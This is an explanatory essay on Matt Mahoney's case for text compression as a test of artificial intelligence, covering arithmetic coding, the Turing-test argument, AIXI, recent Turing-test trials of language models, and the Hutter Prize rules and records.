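# Mahoney's rationale for a text compression benchmark: compression as a measure of AI

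## What did Mahoney propose, and why would file size say anything about intelligence?

Lossless compression rewrites a file in fewer bits so that a decompressor can restore the original exactly. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed using it to measure progress in artificial intelligence, by giving competing programs the same English text and ranking them by how small a file each one makes. A program can shorten a text only to the extent that it can predict what comes next, and predicting what people will write requires much of what people know. A program that compressed human text perfectly would therefore have to know what the writers knew, and the size of a compressed file would show how far another program falls short of that.

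The proposal rests on three claims:

- (a) Compressing text and predicting it are the same problem.
- (b) A perfect model of text would pass the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone.
- (c) Short of perfection, better compression means more intelligence.

Claim (a) is mathematical and very nearly right. Claim (b) is a philosophical argument about an ideal program. Claim (c) is an empirical conjecture, which a benchmark needs because every program it ranks is imperfect.

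### The 1999 paper and the 2006 essay

Mahoney made the case in two documents that readers often treat as one. The earlier, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999), is a single page in the July 1999 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. In it, he proposed compression on a standard set of texts as an "objective and quantitative alternative test for AI". He was then a doctoral student at the Florida Institute of Technology, trying to estimate what it would cost to build a model of English. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, he called the page a poster in support of that work.

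The later document, Mahoney's (2006) *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, is a long web essay defending his new public ranking of compression programs and the related Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds. The university copy is marked as last updated on 20 August 2006. A nearly identical copy on Mahoney's own site is dated 23 July 2009 because he moved the site that day. The essay was already in circulation by 13 August 2006, when Bowery (2006) posted an excerpt to a Usenet discussion group under the title *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*.

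In 1999 Mahoney called optimal compression a harder problem than passing Turing's test, but in his 2006 essay he called the two equivalent. The essay also cites Hutter's theorem that an idealised agent in an unknown environment does best to assume that the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed controls that environment. The argument about text does not need this theorem. On Usenet, David Kinny objected that Hutter's method is too slow to have any bearing on machines with realistic resources. Mahoney replied that the prize served the "lesser goal of language modeling" and called the approach "admittedly controversial".

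### From predictions to bits

A compressor has a model and a coder. The model is a language model in the broad sense of a rule that assigns a probability to every string of text, usually by predicting each symbol from the ones before it. The coder assigns short codes to probable strings and long codes to improbable ones, as Morse code uses a single dot for E. In *Data Compression Explained*, Mahoney (2010) calls coding a solved problem. No general procedure for finding the best model can exist, so all the difficulty, and any intelligence, is in the model.

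Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the ideal code length for a text of probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. No code that a decompressor can read unambiguously is shorter on average. Halving the probability adds one bit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities predicted for its successive symbols, so its ideal code length is the sum of theirs.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three symbols that occur in a short text. Encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. If a second model assigns each of those symbols a probability of 1/2, encoding the same text takes only 3 bits, so better prediction alone halves the file size.

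Arithmetic coding compresses a real file to almost exactly this length. Mahoney cites Howard and Vitter's *Analysis of Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (1992), which describes the steps. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next symbol, each as wide as that symbol's predicted probability. It keeps the slice for the symbol that comes next, divides that slice according to the next prediction, and repeats this until the end of the file. Then it writes just enough binary digits to identify the final slice.

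For the first model above, the first symbol's slice might run from 0 to 1/2. The second symbol's slice is a quarter of that, perhaps from 1/8 to 1/4, and the third's is an eighth of the second's, perhaps from 8/64 to 9/64. This final slice is 1/64 wide, the product of the three probabilities. The six binary digits 001000 identify it, because every binary fraction that begins 0.001000 lies inside it. The second model ends with a slice 1/8 wide, for which three digits are enough. To restore the text, the decompressor runs the same model, cuts the same slices, checks which one contains the number, and writes out the matching symbol.

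Rounding up to a whole number of bits adds very little to the length of a compressed file. In a worked example by Howard and Vitter, an adaptive model codes the eight letters "abacbcba" at an ideal length of 14.469 bits, and the actual file takes 15. A fixed model that gave a, b and c a probability of one third each would have needed only 12.7 bits, because eight letters are too few for the adaptive model to learn much from. For a whole book, a bit or two of overhead is negligible.

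This division of labour also answers the objection that people understand language very well yet cannot compress it. Mahoney replied that people have the model, which is the hard part, but cannot do the easier job of coding, because the coder and decoder must agree exactly on every probability. No two people agree that closely, and one person's expectations change from day to day, whereas a computer can repeat its calculations exactly.

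So a good predictor makes a good compressor. Mahoney's ranking relies on the reverse inference, from a small file to a good predictor. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that an efficient compressor yields an equally good efficient predictor if it preserves alphabetical order, meaning that texts earlier in the alphabet get earlier codes. Without that property, the inference can fail badly if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers widely assume they exist.

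For example, each text might consist of a long random-looking string followed by the short secret key that generated it. A compressor can store only the key and let the decompressor regenerate the string. A predictor working from left to right reaches the string before the key and cannot guess any of it. With unlimited computing time, it could predict the string by running the compressor on every possible continuation and comparing code lengths. This exception matters little for Mahoney's benchmark, because the strongest text compressors he describes already contain a predictor and apply arithmetic coding, which preserves order, to its explicit predictions.

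Researchers report code length under several names. Cross-entropy is the average code length when text from one distribution, P, is coded with a model M of it:

H(P, M) = −Σ P(x) log₂ M(x)

Cross-entropy is lowest only when the model M equals the source P. It then equals the entropy of P, the lowest average code length any compressor can reach. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy per word or per token (the chunks into which a language model divides text), so 3 bits per word is a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely words. Bits per character (bpc) is the code length in bits divided by the number of characters, and lower is better. At 1 bpc, a billion characters would fit into 125 million bytes.

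Today's large language models are trained to minimize the same quantity. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which describes a test that scores these models as compressors, notes that their training loss is code length up to the base of the logarithm. The test divides code length by the size of the original text in bytes, because models split text into tokens differently and per-token figures would not be comparable. It leaves out the space needed to store the model, which Mahoney's ranking includes.

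### Why prediction takes knowledge

Mahoney's best-known illustration comes from speech recognition. A recogniser receives a sound x and looks for the text s with the highest probability given that sound. By Bayes' rule,

P(s|x) = P(x|s) P(s) / P(x)

and since P(x) is the same for every candidate, the task is to maximise P(x|s)P(s). The first factor is an acoustic model: how likely is this sound, if these were the words? The second is a language model: how likely would anyone be to say these words at all? "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound about the same, so the acoustic model can't separate them, and the decision falls to P(s). If the language model rates the first phrase a million times more probable than the second, it settles the transcription, and it also gives the first phrase a code about 20 bits shorter.

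Mahoney took this decomposition from a 1997 article on machine translation by Kevin Knight. It also applies to translation and to recognizing handwriting and printed characters if the first factor is changed. The example is a standard one in the field. A speech course at Columbia University uses "wreck a nice peach", and *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), contrasts "back soonish" with "bassoon dish".

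From this Mahoney argued that text compression is "AI-hard". He used the term informally for a class of problems where solving one amounts to solving all of them. He limited the class to systems that read or write natural language, leaving out vision and robotics. The Bayes formula supports only the weaker claim that a good recogniser or translator needs a language model. It also needs the formula's other factor, which a language model doesn't supply. A flawless model of English would not tell a translator which French sentences correspond to which English ones.

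Rejecting "reckon eyes peach" also takes little knowledge, since counting common word pairs would be enough. The 1999 paper gives an example that takes more. Filling the blank in "Roses are ___" seems to require the same knowledge of the world as answering the question "What are roses?" A program that can fill the blank has, in some form, the information it needs to answer the question.

Hutter gives a longer example in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*. He removes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about markup languages, the codes that structure web pages, and considers what a reader would need to know to restore them. A reader with no English might restore "HTML" and "XML" before "documents" near the end by matching the pattern of the opening sentence. Someone who knows English would get "represented" from the grammar, and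 "two" by counting the types of reference the sentence then lists. Restoring "reference" takes some grasp of the article's topic. Only someone who knows markup languages would supply "attribute values", or guess that the missing first word is "SGML", an older relative of HTML.

Each of these abilities saves bits. A model that cannot count might give equal probability to "two", "three", "four" and "several", and need 2 bits to encode the word, while a model that can count needs almost none. Knowledge can therefore make the compressed file smaller. But a program would save the same bits if it had merely seen a near-identical sentence earlier in the file, and the total size does not show which was the case. Hutter goes further and holds that a program that restores missing words as well as a person should count as understanding as much. This is a view about what understanding is, which the passage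 illustrates but does not prove.

Mahoney looked for experimental support in 1999. He ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, both reduced to 26 letters and the space. The best program, rkive, reached 1.86 bits per character on the first book and 1.94 on the second, while experiments with human guessers had put the entropy of such English at no more than 1.3. He then scrambled the texts by swapping pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The swaps are reversible, so they remove no information, but they break up spelling, grammar and sense. The programs compressed the scrambled texts less well, and the better programs' results generally worsened more.

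Mahoney read this as evidence that better compressors make more use of the syntax and meaning of English. The result is real, but this interpretation is generous, because swapping two words also breaks up runs of letters that cross from one word into the next. That would worsen compression even for a program that only remembers which letters tend to follow which. Mahoney himself wrote in 2006 that none of the common general-purpose compression methods modelled text beyond the level of the word.

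### Why not test intelligence directly?

Mahoney preferred compression as a measure because it is "quick, quantitative, objective, and repeatable". A live Turing test needs paid judges, and its outcome depends on who they are, so organisers would have to average over many people. He ruled out lossy compression, which preserves the ideas but not the exact wording, because it would also need somebody to judge whether the restored text still meant the same. He also thought it would gain little. If a sentence has 1,000 equally good phrasings, not recording which one was used saves only log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits.

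Testing a language model inside an application has a different drawback, which is that the result also depends on the rest of the system. The number of words a speech recogniser gets wrong depends partly on its acoustic model, so two language models can be compared only if the rest of the recogniser stays the same. Speech researchers commonly scored the language model by itself, using perplexity, and Mahoney cited a 1998 study by Stanley Chen and colleagues as evidence that this worked at least as well as the alternatives. Jurafsky and Martin still call perplexity the standard measure for scoring a language model by itself, though they prefer testing the model in a real application, which is often too expensive.

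When Mahoney wrote, researchers already disagreed about how well perplexity measures a language model's usefulness. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports an experiment by Lee and Chen that supports his view. With the same acoustic models and test material, a language model that used one previous word had a perplexity of 110, and the recogniser got 7.4% of words wrong. Using the two previous words reduced perplexity to 58 and the error rate to 5.1%.

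Other researchers found only a loose link between perplexity and speech recognition errors. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, wrote that recent work had shown the correlation to be weaker than people once thought. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006), from the same year as Mahoney's essay, treated the poor correlation as well known. According to the 2006 paper, the likely reason is that perplexity measures prediction on correct text, while a recogniser has to choose between the right words and wrong ones that sound like them. A model can therefore save many bits on ordinary sentences without being any better at that choice.

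## Would a perfect text compressor pass the Turing test?

The loose link between perplexity and speech recognition is a problem for claim (c), which is about imperfect models. In 2006, Mahoney offered a short derivation of claim (b), which is about a perfect model.

### The derivation

Mahoney begins by assuming that the judge and the human contestant in Turing's game share a language model P, so that both would answer any question in the same way. He also assumes that the judge evaluates answers with P, and so notices an answer that he or she would not have given. Then he supposes a machine that can compute P(s) for every string s. A string can be a whole dialogue. If q is everything said up to and including the judge's latest question, the machine can work out the probability of any answer a:

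P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

Here qa is the dialogue with the answer added. If the dialogue so far has a probability of one in a billion, and that dialogue followed by "Red" has a probability of 0.6 in a billion, then a person would answer "Red" 60% of the time. The machine picks its answers at random with the same frequencies, so the judge can't tell it from a person.

A compressor that predicts one symbol at a time can generate an answer without listing every possible one. It draws a symbol from its own predictions, adds it to the dialogue and then predicts the next one. Feeding random bits to an arithmetic decoder does this.

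Real people don't share one language model, but Mahoney argues that this makes the machine's task easier, because a judge who expects people to differ will attribute some of the machine's odd answers to normal variation. People may also be worse at recognising unlikely answers than at avoiding them. A judge who would give answer a rather than answer b may not notice when the machine gives b, which would help the machine.

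These replies don't address a judge who is unusually good at spotting machines, perhaps from long experience with chatbots. The derivation still holds for such a judge, because no one can beat chance if the machine's answers to every line of questioning have exactly the same distribution as people's answers. Differences between people don't matter either, as long as P covers them. For example, a machine that has said it grew up in Leeds will go on answering as people from Leeds do, because q includes everything said so far. So Mahoney didn't need his assumptions about the judge. His argument depends on the machine having P, the distribution of people's answers in conversations of this kind.

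### Harder than the Turing test, or equivalent to it?

This reasoning supports only the claim that perfect prediction is enough to pass the Turing test. Mahoney claimed no more than that in his *Neural Network Compression FAQ*, where he wrote that solving prediction "implies passing the Turing test". The word "equivalent" in the 2006 essay adds the converse, that passing the test implies solving prediction, but his 1999 paper contains a counterexample.

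Write L for the distribution of the human's answers, M for the machine's, and J for the answers the judge expects from a human. In 1999, Mahoney had the machine win when

H_J(M) < H_J(L), where H_J(M) = −Σ M(x) log₂ J(x)

This is again a cross-entropy, the average code length of the machine's answers under the judge's model. It measures how much those answers surprise the judge, and the machine wins if they surprise the judge less than the human's answers do.

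Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people give the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. The judge knows this, so J = L = (0.7, 0.3). The first answer carries log₂(1/0.7) = 0.515 bits of surprise and the second carries 1.737 bits, so the human averages 0.881 bits. A machine that always gives the first answer averages 0.515 bits, so it wins because it is more predictable than a person.

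That machine is useless as a compressor because it gives the second answer a probability of zero, so it has no code for that answer and fails the first time it occurs. A less extreme machine that gives the first answer 90% of the time scores 0.637 bits, which also beats the human. But compressing people's real answers with its probabilities takes 1.10 bits per answer instead of 0.881. Files are shortest only when M = L, which is why Mahoney called optimal compression the harder problem.

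A more careful judge could tell the machine from a person by keeping count. Over ten questions of this kind, the machine would never give the less common answer, which would happen with a person only about 3% of the time. The machine does need M = L to pass against a judge who has unlimited time and looks for any difference. The 2006 equivalence holds for that judge, and the 1999 version is closer to the test as people run it.

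### Between good and perfect

The distribution P in the derivation covers conversation, but the benchmark consists of Wikipedia text. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter estimates that about 75% of the larger file, enwik9, is clean text and the rest is tables, links and markup. If a perfect model of Wikipedia were asked what it had for breakfast, it would continue the way a Wikipedia page containing that question would, perhaps with the next line of a quoted interview. Hutter's defence is that compressing natural language is a hard AI problem whatever else is in the file. That is a reasonable claim about difficulty, but the derivation still needs a distribution over conversations, which the file doesn't provide. Mahoney distinguished building a language model from collecting the knowledge that a particular application needs.

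The larger problem is that claim (c) doesn't follow from claim (b). Around 2000, Mahoney compared more than 30 published language models with Shannon's estimate, based on human prediction, that English has an entropy of 0.6 to 1.3 bpc. He took the comparison to suggest that "the AI problem is close to being solved". This assumes that a model with a bpc close to Shannon's estimate is also close to human ability. The derivation doesn't support that assumption, because it covers only the case where the machine's distribution equals P.

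A doctor's letter of 2,000 characters takes about 2,000 bits at 1 bpc. A model that gives even odds on whether the patient is allergic to penicillin uses one bit to encode the answer. A model that predicts the answer from the rest of the letter saves that bit, or 0.05% of the file. Slightly better predictions of abbreviations and punctuation could easily save more. Slashdot contributor Baldrson argues that the Hutter Prize has an advantage over Turing tests because it rewards incremental improvements. The prize does reward them, but (b) doesn't ensure that they are improvements in intelligence.

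There is a mathematical result about the remaining gap, though it concerns how long an imitation lasts. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(P, M) = H(P) + D(P‖M)

H(P) is the entropy of the text. D(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra code length that the model's errors cause. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses D to calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to identify the machine. Each token shifts the judge's odds by an average amount that depends on D, so halving D doubles the amount of text the judge needs.

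In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) calculated that a judge who decides once the odds reach 10 to 1 needs about log₂(10)/D tokens, with D in bits per token. Liu put D at about 0.20 for a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4, so an ideal judge would decide after about 16 tokens. Liu estimated from an online guessing game that people are 5 to 14 times slower, so they would need roughly 80 to 230 tokens.

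These figures are rough. The forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that the method assumes human judges update in the same direction as an ideal reasoner, only more slowly. It also assumes that language is ergodic, meaning that one long enough sample is statistically representative of the whole. Liu's judge reads but never asks questions, which probably makes the machine harder to detect. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who read transcripts were less accurate than interrogators who asked their own questions.

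Even with better numbers, survival time would not measure intelligence, because D counts every departure from human text, including those that don't matter. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a machine nobody can tell from an expert must be at least as competent as one, but they reject the idea that a machine that competent must be hard to tell from an expert. For example, a program can play Go very well and still be easy to tell from a human player.

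### Would passing show intelligence?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with a table that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some fixed length. It answers by looking up the conversation so far. The machine would pass any Turing test within that length, but the people who filled in the table would have done all the thinking. If Block is right, passing the test is not enough for intelligence, and (b) alone doesn't support Mahoney's inference from compression to intelligence.

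Compression handles Block's objection better than the Turing test does, because Mahoney counts the size of the decompressor. At 1 bit per character, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plausible conversations of 1,000 characters, a number with 302 digits. A table covering them would be vastly larger than any file it helped to compress, so a program that scores well has to produce its predictions from something far more compact. This rules out Block's machine, but it doesn't prove that a program that scores well is intelligent.

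### Lossy memory and the senses

Mahoney's reply that people lack only the coding step doesn't address memory. People remember the gist of what they read but forget the wording, while a lossless compressor has to preserve both. Mahoney agreed that a program that could restore the ideas of a text in different words would be a powerful demonstration of AI, but he ruled out lossy compression for practical reasons.

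Hutter adds that anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by storing a table of corrections, which adds the same amount to every contestant's file size. He also doubts that anyone can say in advance what counts as noise. For example, typing errors that swap y and z may come from particular national keyboards, so they may be more common in articles on some subjects than others, which would be a real pattern for a program to learn.

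This is a good defence of the contest rules if exact wording adds the same number of bits to every program's total, because the ranking then stays the same. But a program that predicts phrasing better than another, and ideas no better, will still have a smaller total. Mahoney's estimate of 10 bits per sentence also assumes 1,000 equivalent phrasings. With a million, it would be 20 bits, a fifth of the code length of a 100-character sentence at 1 bit per character.

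Another objection is that people learn much of what they know by sight and touch. In 2006 Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. He thought it plausible because a machine can learn through words anything that a judge can test through words. For example, a blind person can say what colour the sky is after being told. Typed questions don't test abilities that people can't learn by being told, such as swimming or recognising a face.

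Hutter makes the same argument using the example of the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller, and suggests that a large body of text can determine the meanings of words through their relations to one another. Keller's example doesn't fully support his argument, because she learned language through touch. Mahoney's reply defends (b), because Turing's game is played in text, but passing would show only the kind of intelligence that typed answers can reveal.

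### The appeal to AIXI

Mahoney supports this with Hutter's theorem about an ideal agent called AIXI. The agent exchanges messages with its environment step by step and tries to collect as much of the reward the environment sends as possible. It knows nothing about the environment in advance except that a computer could simulate it.

AIXI considers every program consistent with its observations, gives shorter programs more weight (2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits), and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. Mahoney's summary, that the agent does best to trust the shortest consistent program, oversimplifies this, because several longer programs can together outweigh the shortest. Suppose one consistent program of 10 bits predicts that pressing a button will bring a reward, and three of 11 bits predict that it won't. If these are the only candidates, the weights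 are 2/2048 against 3/2048, so AIXI puts the chance of a reward at 40%, while an agent that trusted only the shortest program would be certain of the reward.

AIXI is by construction optimal on average over environments weighted this way. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that this makes the resulting measure of intelligence subjective.

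No computer can run AIXI either, for a reason closely related to why Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, cannot be computed. Mahoney gives a short proof that it can't. If a program could compute this length, another program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. But that second program would be shorter than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Hutter's restricted version, AIXItl, limits running time to t and program size to l bits. A computer can run it, but in time proportional to t × 2ˡ, so each bit added to the size limit doubles the running time.

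Hutter's account of intelligence combines compression with planning, but compressing a Wikipedia file involves no actions or rewards. His theory gives a general reason to value good prediction. It doesn't show that a perfect model of English would pass a Turing test, or that a somewhat better compressor is somewhat more intelligent.

### Turing tests of language models

No machine had passed the Turing test when Mahoney wrote his essay. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing's own standard was whether a judge would be wrong as often about a machine as about a man pretending to be a woman. The well-known figures of five minutes and 70% come from his separate prediction about the year 2000. In the online game that Liu used, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, and they correctly identified the bots 60% of the time.

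In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of the test closer to Turing's. Each judge held two text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to pick the human. The judges were undergraduates and paid online participants, who played 1,023 games. In some games, the researchers used a persona prompt to have the model play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

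The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), reports that a third system passed. According to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026), this result came from a replication with 396 games of 15 minutes each, in which GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5.

| System | Persona prompt | Picked as human, 5 minutes | Picked as human, 15 minutes |
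|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based 1960s chatbot | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |

A machine that answered exactly as people do would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so its conversation measurably differed from the human contestants', and judges preferred it. Mahoney's 1999 inequality covers this case, in which a machine wins by fitting the judge's expectations better than a real person does. Those expectations were mostly about manner. Linguistic style made up 27% of judges' reasons and conversational flow 23%, while only 12% of judges tried questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the Turing test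 increasingly measures humanlikeness.

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's weights. In Mahoney's formula, the prompt is part of q, the text that comes before the answer. So for imperfect models, the Turing test result depends heavily on instructions as well as on how well the model predicts text. ELIZA, which has no statistical model of language, did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona.

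Other trials had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, with 17 of 36 final verdicts correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, but a trial with so few games could easily miss a moderate advantage for the judges. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people shown a real group discussion and a generated one picked the real one 61% of the time. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that speech is still harder to imitate, as judges took the best English system for a human 37.8% of the time and human speakers 86.7%. That doesn't count against (b), which concerns text. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out a more relevant limit: text trials last minutes and use strangers as judges, and judges with more experience of language models do better.

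The modern systems in these trials also differ from the machine in Mahoney's derivation. Developers train them to predict text and then train them further as assistants, which makes their answers less like a person's. A perfect model of human conversation would not need instructions to stop sounding like an assistant. Passes by these systems therefore can't confirm (b), though they fit the idea that learning to predict text provides much of the ability needed to pass. They do refute the converse for games of this length, since imperfect predictors have passed.

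## How do the benchmark and the Hutter Prize keep score, and what have they shown?

Mahoney's *About the Test Data* defines the benchmark's main test file, enwik9, as the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia dump of 3 March 2006. A smaller file, enwik8, contains the first 100 million bytes.

Hutter considers Wikipedia a good snapshot of human knowledge. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, he adds that misspellings are very rare in it, so programs use few bits to encode noise. It also helps that researchers had already measured how well people predict English. A gigabyte is roughly the amount of language a person takes in while growing up. At 150 words a minute and six bytes a word, hearing that much would take about 18,500 hours, or two and a half hours a day for 20 years.

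### Why the decompressor counts

If only the compressed file counted, anyone could win by submitting an empty archive and a one-gigabyte decompressor that contains enwik9 and prints it. A less blatant contestant could hide a large dictionary in the decompressor, or the weights of a pre-trained model. Both contests therefore add the size of the decompressor. If a model M takes L(M) bits to store, the total for a text X is

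L(M) + log₂(1/P(X|M))

The second term is the code length of the text under the model. Memorising a passage moves its bits from the second term to the first and saves nothing. Stored knowledge helps only if it saves more bits than it takes up.

This rule comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. An archive and its decompressor together are a program that outputs enwik9, so the size of every entry is an upper limit on the length of the shortest such program. Nobody can compute that length, so a contestant who reached it could not know they had.

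Hutter suggests in a thought experiment that this program might be only a few kilobytes long if the universe runs on simple computable laws. It could simulate the universe, find enwik9 inside the simulation and print it. No real computer could finish running it, so the contests reward only regularities that a program can find and use in a practical amount of time.

### The prize and its rules

Mahoney's benchmark offers no prize money. Jim Bowery suggested a cash prize, and Hutter funded it. In August 2006, Baldrson's *Compress Wikipedia and Win AI Prize* announced €50,000 in prize money for compressing enwik8 better than Mahoney's program paq8f.

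Hutter started with the smaller file because many compressors crashed on enwik9 and home computers had little memory. The first winner, Alexander Rhatushnyak, had no suitable computer, so he cycled 8 km to a friend's to test his code. In 2020 Hutter raised the file size, the prize money and the limits on time and memory tenfold, which made the file enwik9 and the money €500,000. Nobody beat the starting record for nearly a year, so he began relaxing the target by 5,000 bytes a day. Artemiy Margaritov won in May 2021 with an entry that would have qualified even under the original target.

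The current Hutter Prize rules set the award at

€500,000 × (L − S) / L

where L is the previous record and S is the new total. The fund stays at €500,000 after each award. An entry has to improve the record by at least 1%, which earns €5,000, so the next winner needs a total below about 109.7 million bytes.

Each program has to finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test. That is 49 hours on one of Hutter's test machines, which scores about 1,427. A program may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, but no graphics processor (GPU). Hutter wants to reward ideas, and he argues that GPUs disadvantage any method that doesn't suit them. Bowery (2024) defends the limit as a guard against a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds because it happens to fit the available chips.

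The benchmark has looser rules than the Hutter Prize. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists running time and memory but ranks programs by size alone, and many of the top entries use GPUs.

### Twenty years of records

| Date | Program | Contest | File | Total bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f | Prize baseline | enwik8 | 18,324,887 | 1.47 |
| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | Prize | enwik8 | 17,073,018 | 1.37 |
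| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | Prize | enwik8 | 16,481,655 | 1.32 |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | Prize | enwik8 | 15,949,688 | 1.28 |
| November 2017 | phda9 | Prize | enwik8 | 15,284,944 | 1.22 |
| July 2019 | phda9 1.8 | Prize baseline | enwik9 | 116,673,681 | 0.93 |
| May 2021 | starlit | Prize | enwik9 | 115,352,938 | 0.92 |
| July 2023 | fast-cmix | Prize | enwik9 | 114,156,155 | 0.91 |
| October 2023 | nncp 3.2 | Benchmark | enwik9 | 107,261,318 | 0.86 |
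| February 2024 | fx-cmix | Prize | enwik9 | 112,578,322 | 0.90 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Prize | enwik9 | 110,793,128 | 0.89 |
| September 2026 | tufazip | Benchmark | enwik9 | 105,388,353 | 0.84 |

Rhatushnyak won all four enwik8 awards, and the record for that file fell by 17% in eleven years. The prize record for enwik9 fell by 5% between 2019 and 2024. Scores on the two files are not comparable. In Mahoney's table, phda9 1.8 compresses enwik8 to 1.20 bits per byte and enwik9 to 0.93, probably in large part because the longer file gives it more text to learn from.

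The program fx2-cmix totals 110,793,128 bytes on the prize's list but 110,351,665 on Mahoney's. According to *fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024), the self-extracting archive takes 110,351,665 bytes and the compressor that made it takes 441,463. The prize counts both, while Mahoney's list counts only the archive. If the prize didn't count the compressor, a contestant could prepare an archive on a supercomputer and submit a "compressor" that ignores its input and writes out the finished archive.

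In June 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page still named fx2-cmix as the latest winner. Its list included neither Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex nor *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission that builds on it.

nncp led the benchmark's March 2026 table but has since lost the lead. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reports that its program took second place on 7 September with a result about 1.9 million bytes smaller than nncp's. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that a dozen programs could beat tufazip by 21 November. All of them combine a neural network with other kinds of model.

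### How the leading programs predict

The prize winners since 2021 belong to the family of cmix, Byron Knoll's context-mixing program. Mahoney describes context mixing as a method in which many models each predict the next bit and a small neural network combines their predictions. One model might base its prediction on the last three characters, another on the current word and the one before it, and another on what came next the last time the same long string appeared.

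To combine them, the mixer converts each probability pᵢ to sᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), adds up the results with a weight wᵢ for each model, and converts the sum back to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ wᵢsᵢ))

Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the next bit is 1 and another gives 60%. Their converted values are 2.20 and 0.41. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the sum is 1.92 and the combined prediction is 87%. If the bit is 1, the mixer raises both weights, the first about five times as much as the second because the first model was more confident. The weights therefore keep shifting towards the models that predict the current kind of text well.

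Orav and Knoll's fx2-cmix combines 461 models. It reduces words to their stems and sorts some into classes such as articles and conjunctions, so that certain models can skip a conjunction and predict from the words around it. Orav and Knoll credit these word classes with large gains. They also reordered the Wikipedia articles to put similar ones near each other, using a separate pre-trained model that represented each article's content as 1,024 numbers. The compressor can then predict an article's text using statistics it recently gathered from similar articles. The stored order counts toward the entry's size, but the large model that helped to find it does not.

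Fabrice Bellard's nncp uses a single large neural network. Since 2021 this has been a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, which predicts the next symbol by weighing the earlier symbols in a long stretch of text. The program first replaces common words and word parts with single symbols. The network starts untrained. It predicts a stretch of text, an arithmetic coder uses the predictions to encode that text, and the network then adjusts its weights to predict similar text better. The decompressor starts from the same untrained network and makes the same adjustments after decoding each stretch, so it always has the weights it needs to decode the next one.

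This is online learning, and it keeps a large model's weights from counting toward the score. Version 3 of nncp had 199 million weights, which would fill about 400 MB at two bytes each, nearly four times the size of the whole compressed file. Bellard's decompressor for version 3.2 takes only 0.63 MB because it contains the learning procedure but none of the learned weights. The drawbacks are that predictions are poor early in the file and the decompressor has to repeat all the training. Compressing enwik9 with nncp takes about 67 hours on a GPU, and decompressing it takes about as long.

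He's tufazip starts from a small pretrained model, compressed to 4.33 MB, and copies its two layers into a twelve-layer Transformer that continues learning from the file. For a billion-byte file, 4.33 MB comes to 0.035 bits per byte, so the pretrained model has to improve predictions by more than that to be worth including. The program takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs.

### Are these programs better than people at predicting text?

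Around 1950, Claude Shannon measured how well people predict English text. A person read part of a passage, then guessed the next character until the guess was right. The text used only 27 characters, the letters and the space. The numbers of guesses contain the same information as the text, because an identical twin who guessed in the same order could use them to recover it. Shannon's estimate for English is a range, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, because the guesses show how a person ranks the possible characters but not how confident the person is in each.

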